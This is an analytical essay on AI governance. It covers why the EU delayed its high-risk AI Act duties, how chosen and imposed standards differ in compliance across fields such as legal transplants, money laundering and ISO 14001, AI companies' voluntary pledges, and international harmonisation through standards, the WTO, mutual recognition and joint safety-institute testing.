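The EU's delay of its duties for high-risk AI systems is the most important case in which outside pressure may have weakened an AI law. The EU may also have delayed them because European companies wanted it to, or because the technical standards weren't ready. The order of events gives weak evidence about which explanation is right.

| Date | Event | Explanation it supports |
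| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi, the former central banker, criticises the burden of EU digital law in a report on competitiveness | European industry |
| 11 February 2025 | The Commission announces a programme to simplify EU law | European industry |
| 21 February 2025 | Trump signs the memorandum threatening tariffs | American pressure |
| July 2025 | More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, ask for a two-year pause; the Commission says there will be none | European industry |
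| August 2025 | European standards bodies miss an extended deadline; the EU and the United States issue their joint statement | Standards; American pressure |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the delay | |

Europe was interested in lighter rules before Trump made his threats, so the threats can't have started that interest. But the Commission changed its mind between July and November 2025, when all three pressures were present.

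The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which depend heavily on harmonised standards that tell a company in technical detail how to meet the law. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule. A concession designed for Washington would probably have started with the general-purpose duties. The EU also added a ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes. American sellers of recruitment software benefit from the delay, but so do their European competitors.

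The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case this took too long. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Anderl and Nöhrer-Resch (2026), in *Die KI-VO der EU steht vor der Anpassung*, think missing standards and guidelines were probably a major reason for the changes, along with delays by member states, including Austria, in setting up what the Act required. According to Teige, the Norwegian ministry's consultation paper gives similar reasons.

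Late standards only partly explain the delay. The Act allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications when standards are missing, though this would have been slow and laborious. Postponing also fits what industry had asked for and the EU's stated aim of making Europe more competitive. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists complaints from start-ups and industry groups alongside the delays to standards and authorities. The two causes overlap in Dansk Industri's *AI-omnibus*, where the Danish industry federation explains the delay by the need to have standards and guidance in place first.

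The companies didn't get everything they might have wanted. Providers who decide that a system on the Act's list isn't high-risk must still register it, although the Commission had proposed dropping this duty. A member of the European committee that drafts the standards wrote in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that the requirements had not changed and that the standards would make compliance clearer but not easier.

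Unfinished standards therefore best explain why these particular duties were postponed, and European industry's campaign helps explain why the Commission chose delay over writing specifications itself. American pressure may have made that choice easier, but the delay would probably have happened without it. The best direct evidence of an American role is a November 2025 Financial Times report in which a senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. This confirms that the two sides discussed the law, but not that the EU changed a date because the United States asked it to.

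## Whether chosen standards are kept better than imposed ones

Paper compliance is the formal adoption of a standard without the conduct it requires. A government can pass a foreign law and never enforce it, and a company can publish a safety policy that its engineers ignore. If Norway's parliament passes an AI law in 2027, the text will closely follow the EU's, but the vote won't show how Norwegian employers treat job applicants. In the early twentieth century, many Chinese firms called themselves limited liability companies, a form taken from Western law, but remained unincorporated family businesses (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001, *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*).

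Supporters of free choice tend to expect volunteers to keep a standard because they want it, while supporters of binding rules expect people to keep it only if they face consequences for breaking it. Each side can find support in older fields, where researchers have had decades to study compliance, but there is much less evidence on AI.

### When an adopter follows through

Suppose that a company has already adopted a standard formally. Doing what the standard requires costs it c, but also brings it a benefit b of its own, such as fewer accidents. If it doesn't bother, somebody finds out with probability q, and the company then loses F, which could be a fine, a certificate or a customer. It does what the standard requires if

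b + qF > c

The figures below are hypothetical.

| Adopter | b | qF | c | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer that wants the practice itself | 4 | 0 | 3 | Follows the standard |
| Volunteer that wants only the certificate | 1 | 0 | 3 | Paper compliance |
| Compelled; the regulator only reads documents | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Paper compliance |
| Compelled; the regulator inspects | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | Follows the standard |

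Volunteers will usually have a higher b, since developers often adopt a standard freely because the practice seems worth having. But some volunteers want the certificate, which they get whether or not they change anything. Compulsion brings in adopters with a low b, so its effect depends on qF, and even a huge fine achieves little if nobody checks. In the adoption game between two developers, b was 2 and c was 3, so a pledge with no penalty would have produced only paper compliance.

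### Forty-nine countries and where their law came from

Berkowitz and colleagues studied why courts and other legal institutions work better in some countries than in others. They compared how 49 countries first acquired a comprehensive formal legal system, mostly in the nineteenth century. Ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their systems largely at home, while the other 39 had received theirs from abroad.

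They classed each of the 39 countries as a "receptive" or "unreceptive" transplant. A country was receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or at least made an informed choice between alternatives. It was also receptive if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified by adaptation, because its early drafts followed French law, its final codes drew mainly on German law, and the drafters left room for local custom. Australia qualified by familiarity, because British settlers brought their own law with them, though this coding ignores Aboriginal Australians, to whom that law was entirely foreign. Eleven countries were receptive and 28 were unreceptive.

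To measure how well legal institutions worked, Berkowitz and colleagues used existing scores from 1980 to 1995 on five subjects: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and low risks of expropriation and of broken contracts. They combined these into one index, which they called legality. Its average across the 49 countries was about 16, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Their main result was roughly

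legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if unreceptive) − 2.1 (if its law is of the French family) + 4.3 (if an OECD member)

An unreceptive transplant scored 3 points lower than a similar country that had developed its own law or was receptive to foreign law. This difference, 70% of a standard deviation, is the transplant effect. Receptive transplants did about as well as the countries where the law had originated. The effect remained when the researchers reclassified doubtful cases such as Mexico and Spain, and it grew to 87% of a standard deviation when they used different scores from 1997–98.

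OECD membership makes the size of the effect uncertain. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD at the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21. With so little overlap, it is hard to separate the effect of a badly received law from other differences between rich democracies and poorer countries. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that poor reception may have kept countries out of the OECD, in which case their estimate of 3 points would be too low. But a country's wealth or politics might explain both its weak courts and its absence from the OECD.

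The scores have limits too. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, doubts that numbers can capture how a legal system works, and notes that broad ratings of corruption or the rule of law are second-hand data, often from policy think tanks and interest groups. The legality scores also describe a whole legal system about a century after the transplant, not whether people obeyed any particular borrowed rule, so they apply to a law like the AI Act only by analogy.

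### Why receptive doesn't mean voluntary

The transplant effect does not prove that chosen law works better than imposed law. The coding table has columns only for adaptation and familiarity, and countries could have either without having chosen the law. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt comes close to treating the effect as such proof when she lists the degree of voluntary choice among the criteria for receptivity.

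| | Receptive | Unreceptive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly the country's own choice | Argentina, Chile | Colombia, Turkey |
| Mostly imposed | Belgium, the Netherlands | South Korea, Indonesia |

France imposed its law on Belgium in 1810, during the Napoleonic wars, and Belgium kept it after independence because the French codes resembled law its people already knew. Colombia freely copied Spain's commercial code of 1829, but did so almost blindly. Its legislators dropped the requirement for state approval of new corporations when most of Europe still had one, then restored it decades later, when most other countries had relaxed theirs. The records contain no reasons for either change.

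The country descriptions in the study also allow a rough count. Of the 11 receptive transplants, about three (Argentina, Chile and Japan) chose their own foreign model, and Japan did so under foreign pressure. Of the 28 unreceptive ones, at least ten chose their own, most of them in Latin America. On this count, choice was no more common among the countries where borrowed law worked well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that choosing a law is enough to make it work.

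A better explanation is that people have to understand a law before they will use it. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that even a ban on stealing raises questions, such as whether it covers taking too much from common land. Judges answer these questions using a shared understanding of the rule's purpose, which a country that copies only the words may lack. Free choice can help by giving a government time to study the law and change it, but Colombia had that freedom and made little use of it.

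Adapting a foreign standard can weaken its protections in ways the legality index can't measure. South Korea's ministry carefully adapted the European model of AI regulation, which left job applicants with much less protection than they would have had in Europe. Companies may comply with the Korean law more fully because it requires less of them. A study that measured only compliance would then rate Korea above the EU, even if Korean applicants suffered more discrimination.

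### Intellectual property: threats, then bargains

Most developing countries own few patents and buy many patented products, so strong intellectual property rules tend to cost them money. Many have still adopted American-style rules that go beyond what the World Trade Organization requires. Honduras, for example, protects copyright for 75 years instead of the required 50.

In *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, Morin and Gold scored 121 developing countries for each year from 1995 to 2008, which gave 1,694 observations. The score runs from 0 to 9 and rises as a country adopts more of the rules that the United States promotes beyond the WTO minimum. They then compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of country characteristics that stayed the same.

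| What changed for a country | Change in score, 1995–99 | Change in score, 2000–08 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US puts it on the Priority Watch List, which carries a risk of trade sanctions | +0.38 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| US reviews its duty-free access | +0.28 | −0.62 |
| Trade agreement with the US in force | No estimate | +1.77 |
| Ten more American training events on intellectual property | +0.09 | +0.16 |
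| Best score in its region rises by one point | +0.15 | +0.10 |

American threats were associated with more adoption in the late 1990s, but not afterwards. Morin and Gold connect the change to a 1999 WTO ruling that the United States could not suspend trade concessions on its own authority. Threats had also begun to look illegitimate, and some countries could now counter them. When the United States threatened Brazil's duty-free access in 2001, Brazil challenged American patent law at the WTO, and the United States dropped its case a month later.

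Trade agreements, training and competition between neighbours had more influence in the later period. Having an agreement in force added almost two points on the nine-point scale. Morin and Gold conclude that coercion tends to start the process, and that other mechanisms then take over and reinforce one another. For instance, countries that signed agreements also received more American training.

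Compulsion did not necessarily give way to free choice. A trade agreement that offers market access in return for new patent rules is a form of conditionality, while training and study in the United States are closer to persuasion. The evidence that threats faded is also weaker than it looks. The watch-list estimate fell from 0.38 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant, but a loss of significance doesn't prove a real decline. The negative figure for trade reviews may mean that countries resented them, or that the United States by then reviewed mainly the countries most determined to resist.

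The average score kept rising after 2000, so countries do not seem to have repealed the rules in large numbers once threats were no longer effective. An imposed rule can therefore last. But Morin and Gold acknowledge that they counted laws, not enforcement. A country that copied American patent law and never enforced it would still have scored highly.

### The money-laundering blacklist

Rules against money laundering offer a better test of conduct, because researchers have tried to break them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989 by a small group of mostly wealthy countries, writes the international standard. For example, banks must find out who really owns an account and report suspicious transactions. FATF reviews each country's laws and practice and publishes lists of countries that fall short.

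In *The Money Laundry* (2011), Sharman notes that no country had laws against money laundering a generation earlier, but more countries now had standard policies on it than had armed forces. Countries adopted these policies partly because they feared being blacklisted. Officials expected investors to avoid a listed country, and one compared the prospect of being listed to a gun held to the head.

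Researchers disagree about whether listing harms a country's economy. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities, which measure lending between banks in different countries. Her main model had complete data for only ten of the 47 listed countries. A later re-analysis covered all 47 and found a fall of only 2–3%, too small to distinguish from no effect. Another study compared listed countries with weighted averages of similar unlisted ones and found economic harm. The threat of listing can work whether or not listing does harm, because governments act on what they expect to lose.

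To see whether the rules changed conduct, Sharman posed as a customer, asked for the kind of untraceable shell company that the global standards forbid, and easily bought one. He later ran a much larger version with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, sending about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper proof of identity, and in about a fifth it asked for none at all.

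These results show paper compliance on a large scale, but countries that had the standard forced on them kept it better than those that chose it. Firms in tax havens, which had been the main targets of international pressure, followed the identity rules more often than firms in wealthy countries such as the United States, which had helped to write the rules.

Pressure may be only part of the explanation. Many tax havens license the firms that set up companies and depend on them for income, while American states let almost anyone do this work. In the inequality, q was probably higher for the Cayman Islands than for Delaware. The United States' role in founding the standard did not raise q for Delaware.

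### Factories that joined ISO 14001

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, is a good comparison for AI management standards. It requires a factory to have a policy, targets, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, and an outside auditor certifies that these exist. It doesn't limit how much the factory may pollute, and the factory doesn't have to publish the audit.

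In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, complied better with the government's rules than others did. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions faster. Cleaner factories may have been more likely to seek certification, so Potoski and Prakash modelled that decision separately, but the correction depends on the quality of the data on why factories joined.

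Their explanation is that certification gives a factory a good reputation with customers, regulators and neighbours, and that audits stop it from keeping that reputation without doing the work. Evidence from Responsible Care, an older chemical industry programme, supports the point about audits. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme had no outside audits at the time, so a company could benefit from the reputation without doing the work.

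Audits don't always prevent organisations from complying only on paper. Olivier Boiral's case studies of certified organisations in Canada describe employees who prepared documents for the auditor and otherwise worked much as before. Certification is also not always a free choice, because Ford and General Motors required it of their suppliers. A supplier that got certified to keep Ford's business had reason to satisfy the auditor, but not necessarily to do more.

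Sharman's shell companies and Boiral's documents have the same cause. Someone rewards or punishes adopters for what is easy to see, while the conduct the standard requires is burdensome and hard to see. The visible part may be a law that a stronger state's reviewers can read or a certificate that customers like. Compulsion is more likely to produce paper compliance where the adopter thinks the rule is pointless or can't afford inspectors, and choice is more likely to do so where the label is valuable and nobody checks the conduct behind it.

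### How companies scored on AI pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security, transparency and other matters, and nine more joined later. Most were American, so for them the commitments were a domestic standard, but they are still a useful comparison because they had no penalties.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

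A zero here means the company had published nothing that earned points. It may have guarded its weights well but kept quiet because describing defences can help an attacker. The rubric measures disclosure, so a company with good publicity and poor security could outscore a more secure company that published less. The low scores therefore show that, two years on, outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises, but they don't prove that companies broke them.

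Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52%.

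These criteria require much more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 35% doesn't measure how far a company kept its word. Many signatories did publish a framework, though some, such as Zhipu AI, apparently did not. The scores also don't measure what happens inside a company, so a thorough framework that nobody follows would score higher than a vague one that engineers take seriously.

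The two sets of scores use different rubrics and cover different promises, so the gap between them doesn't show that companies kept the White House pledges better. Neither study has a comparison group of similar companies that made no pledge, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would have scored 83% without signing.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

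The policy was Anthropic's own, so this case is not evidence about foreign standards in particular, but it does show a weakness of any voluntary standard. The cost of a pause, c in the inequality, rises with the strength of the competition, and Anthropic could respond by changing the promise. It did so openly, which makes this different from paper compliance. Keeping the pledge on its website while planning to ignore it would have been less honest, even though the company would have looked more faithful to its promise.

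One reasonable defence of the company is that a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on, but that argument was just as available in 2023. This suggests that companies are most likely to drop the promises that would require the greatest sacrifice, which are often the ones the public most needs.

A law would not necessarily have prevented Anthropic's change. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its safety framework, but lets it revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Governments also revise binding rules. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but that took a proposal, months of negotiation and votes, whereas Anthropic needed only its own decision.

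### Conduct under binding AI law

Few binding AI laws have been in force long enough to show how companies behave under them. One of the oldest is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

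Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These low counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt because a manager looks briefly at the results. Wright and colleagues chose the title because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

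The New York law was binding, but violations had little chance of being caught. Officials mostly waited for complaints, and a rejected candidate who has never heard of the hiring tool is unlikely to complain about it. South Korea's guidelines leave employers a similar way to avoid complying.

Enforcement of the EU's rules on general-purpose models is more active, though very new. At least 30 of the companies that received the AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 had published no summary of their training data. The duty to publish one had applied for a year, so at least some companies seem to have ignored a binding rule while nobody could fine them for it.

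It is unclear how many of the companies that published nothing are breaking the law. The Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line, so a company with only older models could lawfully have published nothing yet. We also don't know how many companies the duty covers. Thirty companies publishing nothing would be a serious failure if it covered 40, but unremarkable if it covered 300.

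The requests already show one way the Code, which has legal powers behind it, differs from a pure pledge. The AI Office can demand answers from companies, whereas nobody could make a company answer questions about its White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues had to work from websites. Whether this improves conduct will depend on what the AI Office does with the answers. A useful early sign would be the share of the 30 companies that publish a summary within a few months, compared with similar companies that received no request.

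### Who volunteers and who is forced

Comparing volunteers with compelled adopters is misleading if the two groups already differed. Suppose that 100 companies sell the same kind of AI product and 40 of them already test it properly. All 40 sign a new voluntary code, along with ten companies that don't test properly. Two of those ten then start doing so. The government later requires the 50 that didn't sign to test, and 25 of them do.

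| | Companies | Test afterwards | Rate | Started because of the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the voluntary code | 50 | 42 | 84% | 2 |
| Compelled by law | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25 |

Companies kept the voluntary code at a much higher rate than the law, but the code changed the conduct of two companies and the law changed that of 25. The rates are useful to a hospital choosing a supplier, because a signature is good evidence that a company tests. The number of companies that changed their conduct is more useful to a government deciding whether to legislate, because it needs to know how many more would test.

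The same selection problem affects most of the evidence above, in different directions. Cleaner factories may have been more willing to seek ISO 14001 certification, which would make the voluntary standard look more effective than it is. FATF lists the countries with the weakest controls, which makes pressure look less effective than it is. The United States put countries on its watch list because they resisted American patent rules. The White House invited the companies it thought most important, and those companies had the staff to write policies whether or not they had pledged anything.

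Selection can also hide a failure of voluntary standards. If the companies with the most dangerous practices don't sign, the signatories' average score may be high while the risk hardly falls. When a single careless developer could cause the harm, the conduct of companies that refuse to sign matters more than the signatories' average score.

However, compulsion may itself change how people feel about a rule. A company that would have tested willingly may do only the legal minimum once the government requires testing. None of the studies above measured this effect. If it exists, it would lower b for those compelled, and could explain some of the gap between volunteers and others that a simple selection explanation attributes to their different starting points.

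### A comparison that would settle the question

A researcher with unlimited power would randomly divide companies that had not yet adopted a standard into three groups. One group would be invited to adopt it, another would be ordered to adopt the same standard, word for word, and inspected, and the third would hear nothing. The researcher would measure the companies' conduct beforehand, a year later, and again after withdrawing the order, to find out whether the compelled companies kept following the standard when they no longer had to.

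No government will do this, but Europe's rules on hiring software could supply part of it. The high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, and some suppliers are adopting them early. Researchers could send each tool pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often the tool treats the two differently. This applies Sharman's method to software and doesn't rely on anything the supplier publishes.

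They would need to start before December 2027 and follow four groups.

| Supplier | Before December 2027 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells in the EU, adopted early | Not yet bound, though expecting to be | Bound |
| Sells in the EU, waited | Not yet bound | Bound |
| No EU ties, adopted anyway | Free choice | Free choice |
| No EU ties, did not adopt | No standard | No standard |

If the suppliers that waited improve sharply after the deadline, while those with no EU ties don't, the law probably caused the improvement. If the voluntary adopters had already improved when they took up the standard, and stay at that level, voluntary adoption worked for them. The tools with no EU ties and no standard show how much hiring software was improving anyway. The comparison could mislead if voluntary adopters differ in ways that change over time, such as having richer customers, so researchers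 should match suppliers by size and market.

The exemption for versions already on sale before the deadline allows another test. Some suppliers will sell an exempt version of a hiring tool alongside a covered one, and researchers could send both the same CVs. Suppliers decide when to update, so which versions are exempt isn't random either, but both products come from the same company, with the same managers and attitude to the law.

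Frontier developers are too few for statistics of this kind. With a dozen companies, one change of chief executive could hide the effect of any law. The best evidence about them would come from evaluators who work inside each developer for several years and record every release, the test results the developer had at the time, and whether it followed its own rules. They would learn most when following a rule would hurt the developer's business, such as when a model fails a safety test a week before a competitor's launch.

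## How international harmonisation affects uptake

If the British AI safety institute reports that a model succeeds in 30% of simulated cyberattacks and the Korean one reports 45%, the Korean test may have given the model more attempts. Neither government can rely on the other's result until they agree on how to run the test. International harmonisation means agreeing on a common standard, or at least accepting work done under each other's standards. It can make a foreign standard worth adopting for a state that would gain little from adopting it alone, even without the threat of a penalty.

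### Choosing between two formats

Suppose Britain wants everyone to report test results in format A and Korea wants format B, because each has already trained its staff to use that format. Both would still gain from using the same format.

| Payoffs (Britain, Korea) | Korea uses A | Korea uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain uses A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Britain uses B | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

If both use A, Korea gets 2. It would prefer that both used B, but it would get only 1 if it switched alone, and Britain would also lose by switching alone. If both use B, Britain would prefer that both used A, but again either country would lose by switching alone. Once they have agreed, neither gains by leaving, so the agreement needs no fines or inspectors. In the earlier game about expensive safety tests, by contrast, a developer always gained by refusing.

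The difficulty is choosing the format. Suppose the two governments choose separately, and Britain picks A with probability p. Korea expects a payoff of 2p + (1 − p) from using A and p + 4(1 − p) from using B. These are equal when p = ¾. In the equilibrium where both governments are unsure what the other will do, each picks its preferred format three-quarters of the time. They match 3 times in 8, and each gets 1.75 on average. Korea would do better by agreeing to use the British format, which would give it 2.

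A government that publishes its format first and convincingly refuses to change it can get the higher payoff of 4. This gives governments a reason to move early and to fight for seats on the committees that write standards. Governments can also trade formats across areas. If everyone used the British format for cyber tests and a Korean one for incident reports, and the two areas mattered equally, Britain and Korea would each average 3.

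### A common form with an empty test behind it

Reporting forms, test formats and definitions of a serious incident mostly fit this game, but burdensome safeguards don't. Suppose both countries have agreed on format A, which includes a line for the result of a weapons test, and that running the test properly lowers Korea's payoff by 1.5. Korea would then be left with 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gets with no agreement. If nobody can tell the difference, it can fill in the line after a quick test that takes almost no effort and keep nearly all of its payoff of 2. Korea would then keep using the agreed form without running the proper test.

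A common reporting form can still help a little with safeguards, because a missing or implausible result is easier to notice when every report has the same layout. This makes paper compliance more likely to be discovered, but it doesn't create a penalty for it.

Developers have their own reason to want common formats. A company that spends €1 million preparing test results for each of five governments would save €4 million if all five accepted the same report. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked at the G7 summit in June 2026 for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". A developer that wanted easy tests would also have an interest in a single set, though Altman may well want strict ones.

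### Laws, contracts and government purchasing

When a technical standard has legal force because a law cites it, the legislature can remove that force by changing the law. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that Colorado has repealed and replaced its 2024 law, which offered a defence to companies that followed either ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, or NIST's risk framework. Companies in Colorado lost one reason to follow these documents, even though neither document had changed.

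A customer can also write a standard into a contract, and the largest customers are often governments. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the software bill of materials as its precedent. This machine-readable list of a program's components helps a buyer find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The list became a de facto requirement in the United States after an executive order and later purchasing rules, without any treaty.

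Wasi and colleagues want AI systems to carry a file in a common format. It would contain at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups, along with energy use and the origin of the training data. Each country would keep its own legal limits, so two regulators could read the same figure and decide differently whether to allow a hiring tool. This is a sensible use of harmonisation, because states would have to agree only on the form. But a government couldn't learn from these three subjects whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

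They also describe this route as adoption through procurement rather than law, but it is still conditionality for a supplier that depends on government contracts.

### European harmonised standards

Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The Commission asks two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standard and then checks the result. The presumption applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may prove compliance by another method, but it has to work out that method itself and convince the regulator.

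CEN and CENELEC missed their extended deadline in August 2025. That October, they decided to let the most delayed drafts skip a final vote, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. The delay is partly because the Act requires protection of fundamental rights, which committees of engineers have little experience turning into testable requirements.

A harmonised standard can begin as an international one. Agreements with ISO and IEC allow CEN and CENELEC to adopt international texts, as they have done for AI terminology. If the text meets the Act's requirements, a company outside Europe that already follows it gets the Act's presumption of conformity at little extra cost. Delays in producing standards weaken this route, because a company deciding today what to build can't follow a standard that doesn't exist yet.

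### The World Trade Organization's rule

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

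The WTO's rule on using international standards has some force, as Peru's case against the EU showed in 2002. The EU allowed only one species of fish, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used this standard, which would have informed shoppers well enough. But it put the burden of proof on Peru, so a government that departs from an international standard doesn't have to justify itself until someone has made a case against it.

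If ISO published a standard for testing AI medical devices, a country that wanted a different test would need a reason that could survive a legal challenge. This encourages governments to adopt the ISO standard, including governments that had little say in it. It could also discourage them from setting a stricter test if the ISO one were weak, although a careful government would have a good defence under the exception for ineffective standards.

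The rule has limited application to AI. The agreement applies to goods, and a chatbot that runs in a foreign data centre looks more like a service, which comes under different WTO rules. The few international AI standards mostly concern vocabulary and management, so many frontier tests have no relevant international standard yet. Enforcement is also weaker than in 2002. The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 and now has no judges, but a government that loses a case can still appeal to it unless both sides have accepted a substitute procedure, as the EU and China have.

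### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition lets states cooperate without adopting the same rule. Usually, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's requirements, and the importing country accepts the laboratory's certificate. A Canadian company could get its medical AI checked against EU law in Toronto without Canada having to pass a similar law, though Canadian testers would have to learn the EU's rules.

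Under the AI Act, the EU can authorise testing bodies in another country to do the work of European ones if it has an agreement with that country. Such agreements depend on trust between regulators, which can take decades to build. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. The part on medical devices never worked in practice, and inspectors of medicine factories did not fully rely on each other's inspections for human medicines until 2019.

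Recognition can also put pressure on a government whose exporters rely on it, even if that government never agreed to copy the other side's law. Swiss medical devices had easy access to the EU market until May 2021, when the EU declined to update the relevant agreement during a wider dispute about its relations with Switzerland. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU and new labels.

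For frontier models, mutual recognition would mean that Korea accepted a British test of dangerous capabilities instead of repeating it. That would save developers time, but a mistake or a lenient tester in one country would put both at risk.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate isn't enough for the AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act, though a company may think it does because both require risk management. Dhiman explains that the two assess different things.

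| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, for a high-risk system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is under assessment | How an organisation manages its AI | A particular system and its intended purpose |
| Which risks count | Largely for the organisation to work out from its context | Those the law protects against, to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who assesses | An accredited certification body | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body |
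| Result | A certificate, typically valid for three years with yearly audits | A declaration of conformity and the CE mark |

If a company sells credit scores to European banks, its auditor can confirm that it has assigned someone to look for bias and reviews their findings every year. The audit doesn't establish that the company's current scoring system uses suitable data, keeps the required logs or lets a bank employee override a bad score. The company could have an excellent management system and still have a non-compliant product, for example because it has found a problem but not yet fixed it.

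Under the EU AI Act, only harmonised standards with a reference in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them. The European committee is writing a separate quality management standard to fit the Act.

Certification still helps a company somewhat with the Act, because the company will already have an inventory of its AI systems, records of risks and people responsible for them, and can reuse much of this. Dhiman proposes a single set of controls and evidence for both certification and the Act, while keeping certification separate from legal conformity. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in a long field study, so it is uncertain how much work it would save.

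### The Hiroshima framework

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. An organisation answers questions in seven areas, such as how it identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

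Twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported under the Hiroshima AI Process when the OECD analysed the answers in September 2025. Many of the others were Japanese. The "friends group" that supports the process had 49 countries and the EU as members when it started in May 2024. Governments gave their support more readily than companies completed the form, as we would expect, since giving support takes less effort.

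The group of twenty is small, but it includes several of the developers that matter most for severe risks. The form took them little work because they already published system cards and safety frameworks. They faced no legal penalty for refusing, so their participation looks voluntary. Their participation is weak evidence that they changed anything, because a company can answer every question by describing what it already did, and the OECD doesn't inspect companies' laboratories.

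Under the framework, organisations are asked to update their answers. The first reports provide only a starting point for comparison with later ones. If Google's second report described a test that it started after the first, researchers could ask whether the framework had prompted it.

### What the institutes have tested together

Governments announced an international network of AI safety institutes in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met that November in San Francisco. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

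By July 2025 the members had run three joint testing exercises:

- The first, in 2024, tried out common tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, including tests of general knowledge and performance in several languages.
- The second compared how well two models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.
- The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

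The exercises were mainly meant to improve the methods. In the first exercise, small differences in how the institutes set up a test changed the results, a problem that a common format should solve. Work in many languages is also hard for one institute to do alone, because someone has to judge whether a refusal in Telugu really is a refusal. The network has therefore produced something its members could use, and they were willing to do the work without being compelled.

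The institutes' test of Llama 3.1 has not shown that developers will accept a bad result, because anybody could already download the model and the test couldn't delay its release. The institutes also depend on access to models. Broadband Breakfast reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline. Under a ban like that, foreign institutes could agree on a test but be unable to run it.

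### The Council of Europe convention

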